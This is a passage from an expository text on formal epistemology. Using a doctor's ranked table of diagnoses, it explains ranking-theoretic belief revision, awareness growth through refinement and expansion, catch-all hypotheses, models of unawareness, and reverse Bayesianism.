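| Malaria, rash | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The doctor switches to flu after the first test, returns to a cold after the second, and ends up with the original table. Each possibility's rank rose by 3 after exactly one test, and the subtractions of 1 after the first test and 2 after the second cancelled that increase. The doctor believes in a cold as firmly as before, and the ranking contains no trace of the tests. If the table had included dengue, none of the tests would have counted against it, so it would have become three ranks more plausible relative to all the others.

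Spohn's rule does no better. A doctor who accepts the three results in the same order, each with firmness 3, ends up believing that the patient has a cold with firmness 3, up from 1 at the start. In the reverse order, the doctor ends up undecided between flu and malaria. The three results cannot all be true in this model, so after accepting the last one, the doctor no longer believes at least one of the others.

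When the doctor treats the tests as certain, the failure is at least visible. The first two results leave only malaria, which has rank 0 with a rash and rank 2 without one. The third result raises both ranks to ∞, so no possibility has a finite rank and the doctor cannot bring the lowest rank back to 0. The three results are jointly inconsistent, so an AGM agent would end up believing everything.

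### Signs of an inadequate algebra

The doctor can recover the lost information by adding up, outside the ranking, the impact of all the evidence against each possibility. If the true possibility is in the model and the tests are sound, at least one total should stay low. Here every total is 3, so either a test was misleading or the model leaves something out. The doctor's model can represent only the first explanation. Two more rounds of negative tests would raise every total to 9 but leave the ranking unchanged.

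No total proves that the model is at fault. How strongly a total suggests this depends on how often the tests fail and whether they fail together. For example, one mislabelled blood sample could spoil all three tests.

Surprise alone is a poor sign that the model cannot express the evidence. The rash surprised the doctor too, but the table already covered it. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson distinguish whether an agent planned to learn something from whether its content was familiar. Their example is a conservationist considering releasing a moth to eat an invasive cactus. If she unexpectedly learns that there will be a drought, she can update as usual, because she had already considered droughts. But if she sees a moth land on a native plant and realises that the moth might itself become a pest, she has to rebuild her model. She already had the concepts of a moth and a pest,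 but had never put them together when thinking about this decision.

A discovery can overturn a large body of opinion without requiring new concepts. Strößner (2021), in *Conceptual Learning and Local Incommensurability*, gives the example of Aristotle's claim that all animals with hair bear live young. The platypus, which has hair and lays eggs, proved him wrong. But Aristotle could have understood the description "a hairy animal that lays eggs", so zoologists only had to stop finding it implausible.

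The plainest sign that a model cannot express some evidence is a report containing a term for which the agent has no proposition, such as the laboratory's "dengue". Without such a report, the agent may still come across something that fits none of its categories, which Strößner considers an obvious motive for forming a new concept. The agent can also miss the problem. Steele and Stefánsson point out that people's models affect what they look for, so a model that seems to work has not passed an objective test. A doctor who checks only for signs of a cold, flu or malaria may never notice a sign of dengue. A colleague who knows about dengue can more easily see that the doctor is describing patients with different illnesses in the same way.

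### Refinement, expansion and restructuring

The repair depends on what is missing. In refinement, the agent splits old possibilities into finer ones. Suppose the laboratory can distinguish two strains of flu. The doctor splits each of the two flu possibilities in two, which raises the total from six to eight. Every old proposition survives, with the same logical relations as before, though "flu" is now a set of four possibilities instead of two. A question that applies to every patient, such as whether there is a cough, would split all six original possibilities.

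To represent dengue, the doctor has to expand the space by adding two possibilities to the original six, dengue with a rash and dengue without one. This changes the logic of the old propositions. "A cold, flu or malaria" was true in every possibility but can now be false. "Not a cold" was equivalent to "flu or malaria" but is now also true of a patient with dengue.

Steele and Stefánsson illustrate both changes with a tenant who is deciding whether to buy a flat. At first the tenant considers only whether the rent will go up. Realising that the landlord might sell the flat is an expansion, because a sale excludes all the possibilities the tenant had considered. Realising that interest rates might rise is a refinement, because each existing possibility splits into one where rates rise and one where they don't.

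Steele and Stefánsson define the difference formally by treating a possibility as an assignment of "true" or "false" to a list of basic propositions, and its length as the number of propositions it makes true. A pure expansion adds possibilities without making any of them longer, and some of the old ones remain. A pure refinement also adds possibilities, but some are longer and none of the old ones remain. The requirement that no old possibilities remain fits interest rates better than strains of flu, since a doctor who learns about the strains can still describe "a cold with a rash" exactly as before. A single discovery can combine expansion and refinement, as when a doctor hears about dengue and the flu strains in the same lecture.

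In both cases, the agent keeps all its old concepts, but in restructuring it merges, drops or redraws some of them. Suppose the doctor stops distinguishing a cold from flu and records both as "respiratory virus". The six possibilities become four. By the rule for "or", a respiratory virus has rank 0 without a rash and rank 2 with one. The doctor used to conclude from a rash that the patient had flu, but can now conclude only that the patient has a respiratory virus.

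Losing a concept in this way is not always a mistake. Steele and Stefánsson mention someone who used to believe in homeopathy, discovers that it has no physical effect, and stops counting it among the possible treatments. They accept that this may be rational learning, but their own model covers only growth in awareness.

### Merging, dropping and redrawing concepts

Strößner studies such changes in dynamic epistemic logic, which represents learning as an operation that turns one model into another. Each model contains a fixed set of logically possible objects, including some that the agent cannot think of. It ranks these objects by plausibility and assigns to each predicate, such as "mammal", the set of objects it would apply to. A statement such as "all whales are mammals" is true by definition if every possible whale is in the set for "mammal". If only the most plausible whales are in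 that set, the statement is merely something the agent believes.

Two objects are indistinguishable when exactly the same predicates apply to both. Strößner uses this definition to work out how each kind of change affects an agent's ability to tell objects apart.

| Operation | What the agent does | Example | Effect on telling objects apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Adds objects to a category | Whales become mammals | Can reduce it, never increases it |
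| Exclusion | Removes objects from a category | Pluto stops being a planet | Can reduce it, never increases it |
| Definition | Gives a new word the meaning of an existing description | "Bachelor" for an unmarried man | None |
| Learning from a prototype | Forms a category from whatever is just like one central example | The everyday concept of a fish | Can increase it |
| Elimination | Empties a word of meaning | Biologists drop "fish" as a category | Can reduce it |

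Exclusion can lose information even when it seems only to tidy up terms. Strößner shows this with four abstract objects, which we can take to be four kinds of patient, with or without flu and testing positive or negative. A doctor believes that flu patients test positive, but can describe one who does not. Suppose the doctor redefines "flu" so that it requires a positive test. A patient previously described as having flu and a negative test then gets the same description as a healthy patient with a negative test. The doctor's belief has become true by definition, and the doctor can no longer express the thought that flu with a negative test is implausible.

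The agent can learn to draw new distinctions only by learning from a prototype. A doctor might meet a patient whose illness matches no known diagnosis and form a new category around that case. No single operation both adds and removes distinctions, so at least one of the two languages, old or new, can express the laws of both. A long series of changes can add some distinctions and remove others, and Strößner suggests that this may be how scientific theories gradually become hard to translate into one another.

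These operations change one predicate at a time. The philosopher Paul Thagard argued in 1992 that scientific revolutions rearrange whole systems of concepts, and that theories of belief revision could capture only the mildest changes, such as adding that a particular animal is a whale or that whales eat sardines. Bozdag and De Benedetto respond in *Taking Up Thagard's Challenge* (2022) by applying revision to the concepts themselves. They replace the agent's set of sentences with a structure that records which concepts are kinds or parts of others, which general rules hold, and which objects are instances of which concepts. The structure is consistent only if the kinds and the parts each form a tree with a single top.

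To revise the structure, the agent adds the new links and any others that follow from them. If the result is inconsistent, the agent finds the largest consistent structures inside it, gives priority to those that contain the new links, and keeps what the most preferred ones share. AGM agents contract their beliefs in a similar way, but here the shared part may lack a top, in which case the agent repeats the step.

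In one example, the agent classifies orcas as whales and whales as mammals, and then learns that orcas are fish. The revised structure keeps orcas and fish but loses the whole mammal branch, including links that did not conflict with the new information. The branch is lost because a structure with both branches would have two tops. Bozdag and De Benedetto accept such losses as typical of revolutions, and note that a weaker definition of consistency would preserve the second branch.

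The method satisfies counterparts of several AGM postulates. A revision always produces a consistent structure, includes the new material if that material is consistent, and adds nothing beyond what expansion would add. Recovery and the Levi identity fail. The method reproduces eight of Thagard's nine kinds of change. The exception is a change in the principle behind the whole classification, as when Darwin grouped species by common descent instead of similarity of form.

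A doctor could use this method to fit dengue into a classification of fevers. But the agent needs the new concept and a preference order over structures before the revision starts. The method also doesn't rank possibilities, so the doctor could not use it to decide how plausible dengue is.

### Why a single state space precludes unawareness

So far, someone outside the model has judged what the agent is missing. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) proved in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* that the kind of model economists normally use cannot itself express the agent's unawareness as a proposition that is true in some possibilities and false in others.

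Economists call possibilities "states" and propositions "events". Let K(E) be the set of states in which the agent knows E, and U(E) the set in which the agent is unaware of E. The symbol ¬ means "not" and ∩ means "and". The proof needs four conditions to hold for every event E.

| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E)) | An agent unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that it does not know E. |
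| KU introspection | K(U(E)) = ∅ | An agent never knows of a particular event that it is unaware of it. |
| AU introspection | U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) | An agent unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E. |
| Necessitation | K(W) = W | An agent always knows what is true in every state. |

Suppose that in some state the doctor is unaware of dengue, D. By AU introspection, the doctor is also unaware of U(D). Applying Plausibility to U(D), the doctor does not know that he or she does not know U(D). But by KU introspection, the doctor does not know U(D) in any state, so "the doctor does not know U(D)" is true in every state and is simply W. The doctor therefore does not know W, which contradicts Necessitation. In symbols,

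U(D) ⊆ U(U(D)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(D))) = ¬K(W) = ∅.

There is therefore no state in which the doctor is unaware of dengue, or of anything else.

Giving up Necessitation does not help much if the agent still knows whatever follows from what it knows. Every event entails W, so an agent who does not know W knows nothing. A doctor unaware of dengue would then not even know that the patient has a fever. Belief defined by a plausibility ranking also satisfies Necessitation and is closed under entailment.

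Before this result, some economists had tried to represent unawareness by letting agents fail to know what they don't know. Dekel and colleagues illustrate this with Sherlock Holmes and Dr Watson. A dog would have barked at a human intruder, and a cat would have howled at a dog. Neither animal made a sound, so Holmes infers that nobody came. Watson misses the significance of the silence and still considers it possible that a human, a dog or nobody came. When nobody comes, he does not know that there was a human intruder, and does not know that he does not know it, so he seems unaware of that event. Yet if unawareness means lacking knowledge at every such level, Watson is aware of his own unawareness in this model, which violates AU introspection.

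Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to two assumptions. The first is that every state is a real possibility rather than part of the agent's picture of the world. The second is that the set of states in which a fact is true determines whether the agent knows it. "The patient has dengue or does not" and "the patient has a rash or does not" are both true in every state, so under the second assumption an agent who knows one must know the other, even without having heard of dengue.

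Not everyone accepts that the theorem rules out standard models. *On the state-space model of unawareness* (Rathke, 2023) argues that one cannot use Necessitation to refute the model, because an agent who is unaware of something violates that condition, and proposes a revised version that permits unawareness. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that standard models may be inadequate for only one of them.

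The theorem still allows us to model unawareness from outside, by giving the doctor an algebra that contains no proposition about rashes. The difficulty arises when the doctor's unawareness has to be an event in the space the doctor reasons about.

### A lattice of state spaces

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, avoided the result by using several state spaces instead of one. The spaces form a lattice, ordered by how much each can express. A poor space might record only whether a patient has a rash, while a richer one also records whether the patient has dengue. Each state in the richer space projects onto a state in the poorer one by dropping the information about dengue.

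"The patient has dengue" is true or false only in states that can express it. The states that an agent considers possible all lie in one space, and the agent is aware of dengue if that space can express it. This space may be less expressive than that of the actual state.

Plausibility and both introspection conditions now hold without ruling out unawareness, because there is no longer a single W and so the last step of the proof fails. "The doctor does not know U(D)" is true in every state that can express dengue, but a doctor who is unaware of dengue considers only states that cannot express it. The doctor therefore does not know this tautology but can still know tautologies about rashes. In the terms of Dekel and colleagues, the assumption that every state is a real possibility no longer holds in the lattice, because the poorer states describe only how the agent sees things.

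In *Awareness and AGM Belief Revision*, Schipper (2026) builds counterparts of the AGM postulates into this framework. Some apply only to evidence the agent was already aware of. For instance, Inclusion implies that if the agent would believe B after learning A, then it already believes "not A, or B". An agent who has never heard of A has no such belief, so the condition cannot apply.

Tautologies can also change an agent's state of mind. Schipper's example is "You suffer from cuppacupitis or you do not suffer from cuppacupitis", which names an invented disease. The sentence rules out no possibilities, but someone who hears it starts to consider the disease. Under the AGM postulates, revising consistent beliefs by a tautology leaves them unchanged.

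In another of Schipper's examples, an agent knows about artery disease and chest pain but not about cuppacupitis. Her poorer space has four states, and she believes that anyone with chest pain has artery disease. When she learns that cuppacupitis exists, she realises it could also cause chest pain, and starts to take chest pain without artery disease seriously. That combination was already one of her four states, but she had believed that it did not occur.

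The doctor's table has no such spare state. A patient who has dengue but not a cold, flu or malaria would have to project onto one of the doctor's six possibilities, but each includes at least one of those three diseases. A lattice can therefore handle refinement directly, but it can represent the discovery of dengue only if the poorer space already has a state for patients with none of the three.

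### Is all awareness growth refinement?

De Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that any correctly described agent already has that spare room. De Canson defends this for probabilities, but most of the argument is about the algebra, and that part applies equally to ranks.

In de Canson's example, someone receives a wrapped book and wonders whether it is a novel or a collection of poems. The person could become aware of new possibilities in three ways:

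- distinguishing poems in prose from poems in verse;
- realising that any of the books could be a hardback or a paperback;
- hearing of short stories for the first time.

Philosophers agree that the first two are refinements, but many regard the third as an expansion, because a collection of short stories is neither a novel nor a collection of poems.

De Canson starts from the meaning of W, which on the orthodox interpretation is the necessary proposition. What is necessary does not change when somebody hears of a new kind of book, so "it is a novel or poems" was never necessary. An algebra that contains this proposition must also contain its negation, "it is neither", because algebras are closed under negation. This negation is a catch-all for everything the person has not thought of, and a modeller does not need to add it in case the person learns something later. When the person hears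 of short stories, "neither" splits into "short stories" and "something else".

De Canson argues that the algebra provides no way to distinguish splitting a catch-all from splitting an ordinary proposition such as "poems", because it records only logical relations. Like a catch-all, "it is not raining" is the negation of something the agent has in mind, yet we could just as well call it "dry" and treat it as an ordinary proposition. In all three cases, the agent learns to tell apart possibilities that used to look the same, so de Canson describes awareness growth as an increase in discernment.

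The hardest case for this view is someone convinced that every book is either a novel or a poetry collection. De Canson replies that such a person has mistaken a contingent proposition for a necessary one. Orthodox models treat agents as perfect logicians, so they cannot represent mistakes of this kind, and the case therefore poses no special problem for awareness growth.

Steele and Stefánsson reject the fixed W as a general model. They question how an agent could grasp the set of all other ways the world might be when, by assumption, the agent cannot describe some of them. They also want to model agents who do not suspect they are missing anything, and see no need to do so from a better-informed point of view. The disagreement is partly about what a model is for. De Canson uses W to represent what is really necessary, whereas Steele and Stefánsson use it to represent what the agent takes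 to be possible.

If de Canson is right, expansion is a refinement of "none of these" rather than a separate kind of change. Restructuring remains separate, because refinement preserves every old proposition, while an agent who merges a cold with flu loses some of them. The doctor's table would also be wrong from the start, since it treats "a cold, flu or malaria" as necessary when it is not.

Even so, the distinction between refinement and expansion matters when using a particular table. The doctor's table has no "none of these" row to refine, so the three negative tests cancel out. If the table had included that row at a finite rank, the same tests would have made it more plausible relative to all the others.

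## Keeping a place for possibilities not yet thought of

The doctor can prepare for an unlisted disease by including a catch-all, "some other cause" (O). If the doctor thinks such a cause is implausible and has no idea whether it would produce a rash, the doctor adds two possibilities to the table, O with a rash and O without one, both at rank 5.

### Rerunning the three tests

Adding the new row doesn't change the six old ranks, so the doctor still believes that the patient has a cold and no rash. Probabilities have to sum to 1, so giving a catch-all a positive probability would lower the total probability of the named diagnoses.

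The doctor now repeats the three tests that cancelled out in the smaller table. Each negative result has an impact of 3 against one named disease and none against O.

| | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, no rash | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Flu, no rash | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Malaria, no rash | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Other cause, no rash | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Cold, rash | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Flu, rash | 2 | 2 | 3 |
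| Malaria, rash | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Other cause, rash | 5 | 2 | 0 |

After one round, the named diagnoses are back at their old ranks, but O has fallen to 2. Before the tests, a rash led the doctor to believe that the patient had flu, but now it would leave the doctor undecided between flu and an unlisted cause. After a second round, O has rank 0 and a cold has rank 1, so the doctor believes that the patient has something not on the list.

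The second round has its full impact only if its errors are independent of those in the first, so the doctor should take fresh blood samples.

### What rank to give it

If O starts at rank k, the doctor comes to believe in it once 3n is greater than k, where n is the number of rounds. That takes one round at rank 2 and eleven at rank 30. At rank ∞ it never happens, which has the same effect as leaving the row out. At rank 0, the doctor would suspend judgment about the cold from the start.

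Choosing a number is hard without knowing what O contains. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, examines the same problem for probabilities. Scientists judge a hypothesis partly by its simplicity and scope, which they can assess only if they know what it claims. The philosopher Patrick Maher held that people can still have opinions about theories nobody has formulated, and can bet on whether the next one will be true. Romanovskiy replies that someone offered a bet on the seventh theory from now might refuse it at any odds. For very general theories, the history of science supports a high probability for the catch-all, because scientists have often failed to think of better alternatives. Romanovskiy doubts that this history offers similar guidance on narrower questions, such as where syphilis came from.

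A record of past surprises can help. Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, considers someone who meets objects one at a time and cannot name any of them in advance, but can still ask whether the next one will be new. Suppose the doctor has seen T patients with k different diseases. Under a rule that Schipper takes from the statisticians Jim Pitman and Sandy Zabell, the probability that the next patient has a disease new to the doctor is

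(αk + θ) / (T + θ).

A higher θ means that the doctor expected more new diseases at the start, and a higher α means that each new disease found does more to raise the expectation of others. With α = 0 and θ = 1, the rule is the one Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838. After 99 patients, it gives a probability of 1 in 100 that the next patient has a disease new to the doctor. If α is 0.5 instead and the doctor has seen ten diseases, the probability is 6 in 100.

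If one rank corresponds roughly to a factor of ten, then 1 in 100 corresponds to rank 2. A doctor following De Morgan's rule would assign rank 5 after seeing about 100,000 patients, so the doctor in the example is rather confident that the list is complete. However, the rule assumes that doctors learn of diseases only by seeing them in patients, and most doctors have also read about some.

Another option is to require a catch-all but leave unspecified both its probability and the probability it gives to the evidence. As Romanovskiy explains, Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015) do this in *New theory about old evidence*. In their example, a hygiene inspector tests five restaurant dishes for Salmonella. She thinks each has a 20 per cent chance of testing positive if the restaurant breaks the safety rules and a 1 per cent chance if it follows them. All five test positive. If she started out thinking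 the two hypotheses equally likely, it is now 3.2 million times as probable that the restaurant breaks the rules as that it follows them. She can't say how probable either hypothesis is, because that depends on the catch-all.

A doctor who left the rank of O open would know that a cold was one rank more plausible than flu, but not whether to believe that the patient had a cold, because that belief requires O to have a positive rank. Such comparisons may be enough for scientists choosing between theories, but not for a theory of belief.

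### What the catch-all predicts

The second round of tests left O at rank 0 both with and without a rash, so the doctor no longer has an opinion about the rash, even though nobody has looked at the patient's skin. If O with a rash had started at 7 instead of 5, it would have ended at 2, and the doctor would still believe there was no rash. The doctor therefore has to decide both how plausible O is and what to expect if O is true.

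Statisticians have long argued about whether anyone can do this. Error Statistics' *The “catch-all” factor* (2015) reproduces an exchange in which George Barnard argues that hypotheses must be very well defined, so that one can compute probabilities for the data. Dennis Lindley answers that the probability of a hypothesis only compares it with the others suggested so far, assuming there is nothing new. If somebody thinks of a brilliant new hypothesis tomorrow, he says, "of course we bring it in". Maurice Bartlett objects that Lindley would then be inconsistent.

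Sometimes it is clear how probable the evidence is under the catch-all. Romanovskiy borrows an example from the philosopher Sherrilyn Roush, in which the only alternative to "Mary is pregnant" is that she isn't. The probability of a positive pregnancy test under that alternative is the test's false-positive rate. The doctor's three tests are similar, because almost anyone without flu should test negative for it, whatever else is wrong with them. The doctor has no comparable basis for predicting a rash.

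Giving O the same rank with and without a rash seems neutral, but a catch-all that is neutral about everything has an unfair advantage. If κ(E|O) = 0 for every observation E, then

κ(O|E) = κ(O) − κ(E).

No observation can then count against O, and every surprising one counts in its favour. For example, a rash, which has rank 2, would lower O's rank from 5 to 3. Probabilities limit this effect because a hypothesis that allows a hundred different outcomes has to divide its probability among them, so it becomes less probable relative to a hypothesis that predicted the actual outcome. The ranking axioms, however, allow all hundred outcomes to have rank 0 given O. A doctor who kept noticing odd but irrelevant details about a patient could therefore come to believe the patient has an unlisted disease. To prevent this, the doctor has to treat such details as equally surprising whether or not O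 is true.

### Taking a new disease out of the catch-all

Suppose the doctor hears of dengue (D) and splits O into dengue and a smaller catch-all, O′, for everything still unnamed. If O keeps its rank of 5, the third ranking axiom requires that

min{κ(D), κ(O′)} = 5.

Neither the newly named disease nor the rest of the catch-all can have a rank below 5, so the disease cannot start out more plausible than the catch-all it came from. Evidence against the listed diseases lowers this limit to 2 after one round of tests and to 0 after two.

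This affects how much evidence the doctor needs to conclude that the patient has dengue. Suppose dengue gets the lowest rank allowed, and a laboratory report then supports it with an impact of 3. Without the earlier tests, the report lowers dengue only from 5 to 2, and the doctor still believes that the patient has a cold. After one round of negative tests, the same report lowers dengue from 2 to 0 and raises a cold to 1, so the doctor believes that the patient has dengue.

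The philosopher of science John Earman had two objections to taking new theories out of a probabilistic catch-all. One is that each new theory leaves less probability for later ones. If the catch-all starts with a probability of 0.1 and each new theory takes half of what is left, the fifth theory gets about 0.003. Ranks avoid this problem because dengue and the remaining catch-all, O′, can both have rank 5. The doctor could keep naming diseases indefinitely without making the catch-all any less plausible.

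Earman's other objection also applies to ranks. A new theory can make older ones much less credible, as Einstein's special relativity did to the theories of Hendrik Lorentz and Max Abraham. But if the new theory takes its probability only from the catch-all, the older theories keep the probabilities they had. Wenmackers and Romeijn deal with this by giving the new hypothesis a starting probability retrospectively and then applying the old evidence to it. After five positive results, the hygiene inspector suspects that her testing kit is contaminated, which would make every test positive. If this hypothesis has the same starting probability as the others, the five results make it 3,125 times as probable as a violation of the rules. The doctor could likewise add dengue to the original table and reapply all the evidence.

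Leaving room for new hypotheses is risky because people can keep inventing ones that fit the data they already have. Standard Bayesianism guarantees that the agent's probabilities eventually merge with those of the true hypothesis. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's method loses this guarantee. The paper proposes a forward-looking version that keeps a form of the guarantee and gives a new hypothesis no advantage for fitting old evidence.

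### Does every model need a catch-all?

De Canson thinks that any correctly described algebra already contains a catch-all. Steele and Stefánsson reject this "catch-all model" as a general account, because they doubt that an agent could grasp every other way the world might be. But they accept that people often reason with vague propositions, and that wise people may do so more than others.

They also consider letting the modeller include a catch-all that the agent implicitly gives probability zero, but think this would only complicate a model of the agent's own reasoning. In a ranking, such a catch-all would have rank ∞ and be useless to the doctor.

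Steele and Stefánsson do use what they call a subjective catch-all for agents who suspect that they are missing something. It stands for possibilities that the agent thinks it may have left out and might later be able to describe. Their main example is a plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. Nobody has tried this on the necessary scale, so the planners should expect consequences they cannot yet name. The plan might look good on every consequence they can name and still be a bad choice once they take the catch-all into account. The doctor's "some other cause" is a catch-all of this modest kind, since it covers only other causes of one patient's fever.

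Romanovskiy rejects two arguments for always including a catch-all. Michael Strevens points out that an agent without one is committed to betting at terrible odds that no plausible new theory will turn up. Romanovskiy replies that anyone who offers such a bet makes the agent think of the possibility, and the agent can then add a catch-all and decline. De Canson argues that an agent should not be certain of something like "it is a cold, flu or malaria" when neither reason nor observation has settled it. Romanovskiy replies that the agent may have assumed it only for now, and that the argument is about how much credence to give a catch-all that the algebra already contains.

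Strevens's point does not really depend on a bet, though. The doctor without a catch-all lost the information from three tests even though nobody had offered one. A doctor who thinks of adding a catch-all row has good reason to do so, especially since it leaves the old ranks unchanged, but this cannot help a doctor who never thinks of it.

### Shadow propositions

The doctor's catch-all would not cover the inspector's contaminated kit. A contaminated kit is not another cause of the fever, because a patient with a cold could also have been tested with one. The doctor needs a way to allow for unknown facts that could be true alongside the named diagnoses.

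In the model from *Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2020), each possibility has its own list of propositions. The list may include "shadow propositions", which are placeholders for things the agent cannot yet describe. Each placeholder is true or false, like any other proposition. Some possibilities may have no shadow propositions, so the agent can be unsure whether it is missing anything.

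When the agent becomes aware of a new proposition, it updates in three steps:

1. It discards the possibilities that have too few shadow propositions to make room for the discovery.
2. In each remaining possibility, it replaces a shadow proposition with the new one. If several shadow propositions might fit, it can split the possibility into several versions.
3. It divides each possibility's probability among its versions, and rescales the total to 1.

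For example, suppose a possibility contains two shadow propositions, one true and one false. When the agent becomes aware of a new proposition p, it may not know which of the two corresponds to p. It then considers two versions of the possibility, one where p is true and one where p is false, and can divide the original probability between them in any proportion. Becoming aware of p has created an uncertainty that the agent could not have expressed before.

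A discovery can also change the agent's opinions about familiar things. Halpern and Piermont describe someone who is confident that they have overlooked nothing, watches another person do something questionable, and concludes that the person is irrational. When the observer becomes aware of a fact they had missed, they have to take more seriously the idea that the other person had a good reason.

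The same reasoning works with ranks. Suppose a colleague orders a blood test that the doctor considers pointless.

| | Before | After hearing of dengue |
|---|---|---|
| No unknown disease, careless colleague | 0 | discarded |
| Unknown disease, colleague with a good reason | 2 | 0 |
| Unknown disease, careless colleague | 3 | 1 |

The doctor at first believes that the colleague is careless. Hearing that dengue exists eliminates the first row, and subtracting 2 from the ranks of the other rows leaves the doctor believing that the colleague had a good reason, even though the doctor has not learned whether the patient has dengue.

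The first step becomes ordinary conditioning on ranks. In the third, the most plausible version of a possibility must keep the original's rank, but nothing has to be divided among the versions. Halpern and Piermont place no constraint on an agent who gave probability zero to having missed so much. Giving that possibility rank ∞ would leave the same gap, but a finite rank would not, as the doctor's case shows.

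### Expecting to discover more

Economists have studied how people choose when they expect to discover outcomes they cannot yet imagine. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) defines a possibility by what would result from each available action. Suppose the doctor can prescribe either of two drugs and knows of two outcomes, recovery and no change. Adding "none of the above" as a third outcome for each drug makes nine possibilities. The doctor can fully describe four of them, and the other five each contain at least one unknown outcome.

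If the doctor then discovers that a drug can cause dizziness, each drug has four outcomes, giving sixteen possibilities. The four possibilities that the doctor could already describe fully stay as they were. Four others had one unknown outcome, and each splits in two because that outcome may be dizziness or something still unknown. The last had two unknown outcomes, so it splits into four.

Karni and Vierø derive two rules for the new probabilities from assumptions about how people choose between bets. The first, known as reverse Bayesianism, keeps the ratios among the probabilities of the fully described possibilities the same. The second does this for the incompletely described ones, counting each together with everything it split into. Neither rule determines how probability is divided between the two groups, so a discovery can leave the agent expecting fewer further discoveries or more.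 They suggest that explorers who mapped a new region had less left to find, whereas the discovery of the structure of DNA showed scientists how much they still did not know.

Rankings use differences where probabilities use ratios. The doctor would keep the distances among the named diagnoses and the distances within O, but could move O as a whole. Spohn's rule does the same when evidence bears only on whether O is true. On hearing of dengue, the doctor might lower O from 5 to 3, so that dengue could enter at 3. The doctor would then expect fewer unknown diseases than before if O′ had rank 6, and more if it had rank 3. Moving O removes the limit of 5, but the two rules do not determine how far it should move.

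*An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø, 2021) extends the theory to many periods. "None of the above" may stand for one unknown outcome, several or none, and the agent can't tell which. An agent that looks many steps ahead therefore can't make a complete plan that it will still want to follow after a discovery, so it has to rely on its best current estimate of what it will later want.

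Karni and Vierø also assign a value to the unknown outcome, which is high for someone excited by the unknown and low for someone who fears it. They imagine a traveller choosing between the familiar route from Spain to India around the Cape of Good Hope and an untried route to the west. On the familiar route, the traveller expects either to arrive safely or to drown. The western route might lead to something else, so a traveller who fears the unknown may choose the Cape. This part of the theory does not work with ranks, because it multiplies values by probabilities and adds up the results. With ranks alone, the traveller could judge an unknown outcome more plausible than a shipwreck, but could not calculate whether the western route was worth the risk.

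## Extending the ranking to new possibilities

A doctor whose table includes a row for "some other cause" can split dengue off from it, but one who listed only the original six possibilities must enlarge the table before any revision rule can apply to the laboratory's report. The conservative way to enlarge it is to keep the old ranks and choose ranks only for the new possibilities.

### Four steps

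The whole procedure goes as follows:

1. Enlarge the space. The doctor adds dengue with a rash and dengue without one. This makes eight possibilities and raises the number of propositions from 64 to 256.
2. Carry over the old ranks. The six old possibilities keep their numbers.
3. Rank the new possibilities. Suppose the doctor reads that dengue is rare locally but often causes a rash, and gives it rank 3 with a rash and 5 without.
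4. Accept the evidence. The doctor now has a proposition for dengue, D, and can apply Spohn's rule to it.

Suppose the positive test leads the doctor to accept dengue with firmness 4. Since κ(D) = min{3, 5} = 3, both dengue possibilities fall by 3. The lowest rank among the other six is 0, so they all rise by 4.

| | Original | Dengue added | After the positive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, no rash | 0 | 0 | 4 |
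| Flu, no rash | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Malaria, no rash | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Dengue, no rash | – | 5 | 2 |
| Cold, rash | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Flu, rash | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Malaria, rash | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Dengue, rash | – | 3 | 0 |

The doctor now believes that the patient has dengue and a rash. Nobody has looked at the patient's skin, so the belief in a rash comes entirely from the gap of 2 that the doctor chose in step 3. If both dengue possibilities had rank 3, the doctor would have no opinion about whether the patient has a rash.

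The ranks chosen in step 3 also determine how strong the test must be. In Shenoy's terms, the test needs an impact of 3 + 4 = 7 to reach firmness 4. A test with an impact of 3 would leave the doctor undecided between a cold without a rash and dengue with a rash.

The laboratory's report gives the doctor both a new concept and a piece of evidence, but the doctor should handle them separately. If the doctor gave dengue rank 0 because the laboratory had reported it, and then applied the test's impact of 7, the doctor would be counting the same report twice and would believe in dengue with firmness 7 instead of 4.

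The ranks given to a new possibility have to reflect earlier evidence. For example, a doctor who would otherwise have ranked dengue at 3 and 5 should add it at 0 and 2 after one round of negative tests for a cold, flu and malaria.

### Reverse Bayesianism

Step 2 assumes that hearing of dengue gives the doctor no reason to change how the old diagnoses compare with one another. Reverse Bayesianism makes the same assumption about probabilities. In ordinary Bayesian learning, evidence eliminates some possibilities, and the probabilities of the rest keep their ratios. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, give conditions under which the ratios should also stay the same when new possibilities are added.

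As in the two-drug example, a possibility, or state, specifies the outcome each available action would have. A new outcome expands the space by adding states while leaving the old ones intact. A new action refines the space by splitting every old state according to the outcome that action would have. Karni and Vierø's examples of new actions include recording sound.

The agent chooses between bets on the states. At each stage of awareness, its choices satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility, so they reveal a probability for each state and a utility for each outcome. An axiom called awareness consistency links one stage to the next. If any two bets on the old states are extended so that both pay the same in each new state, the agent must prefer one extended bet to the other exactly when it preferred the corresponding original. Karni and Vierø compare this to Leonard Savage's sure-thing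 principle, according to which a choice between two options should not depend on the cases where they have the same result.

To see how the axiom fixes the ratios, suppose the doctor's only available action is to send a blood sample to a laboratory. The laboratory can report a cold, flu or malaria, and the doctor assigns these reports probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. One bet gives the doctor a prize if the report is malaria. Another gives the doctor a lottery ticket if the report is flu, and the ticket has a one-in-three chance of winning the same prize. Both bets offer a 0.1 chance of the prize, so the doctor is indifferent between them.

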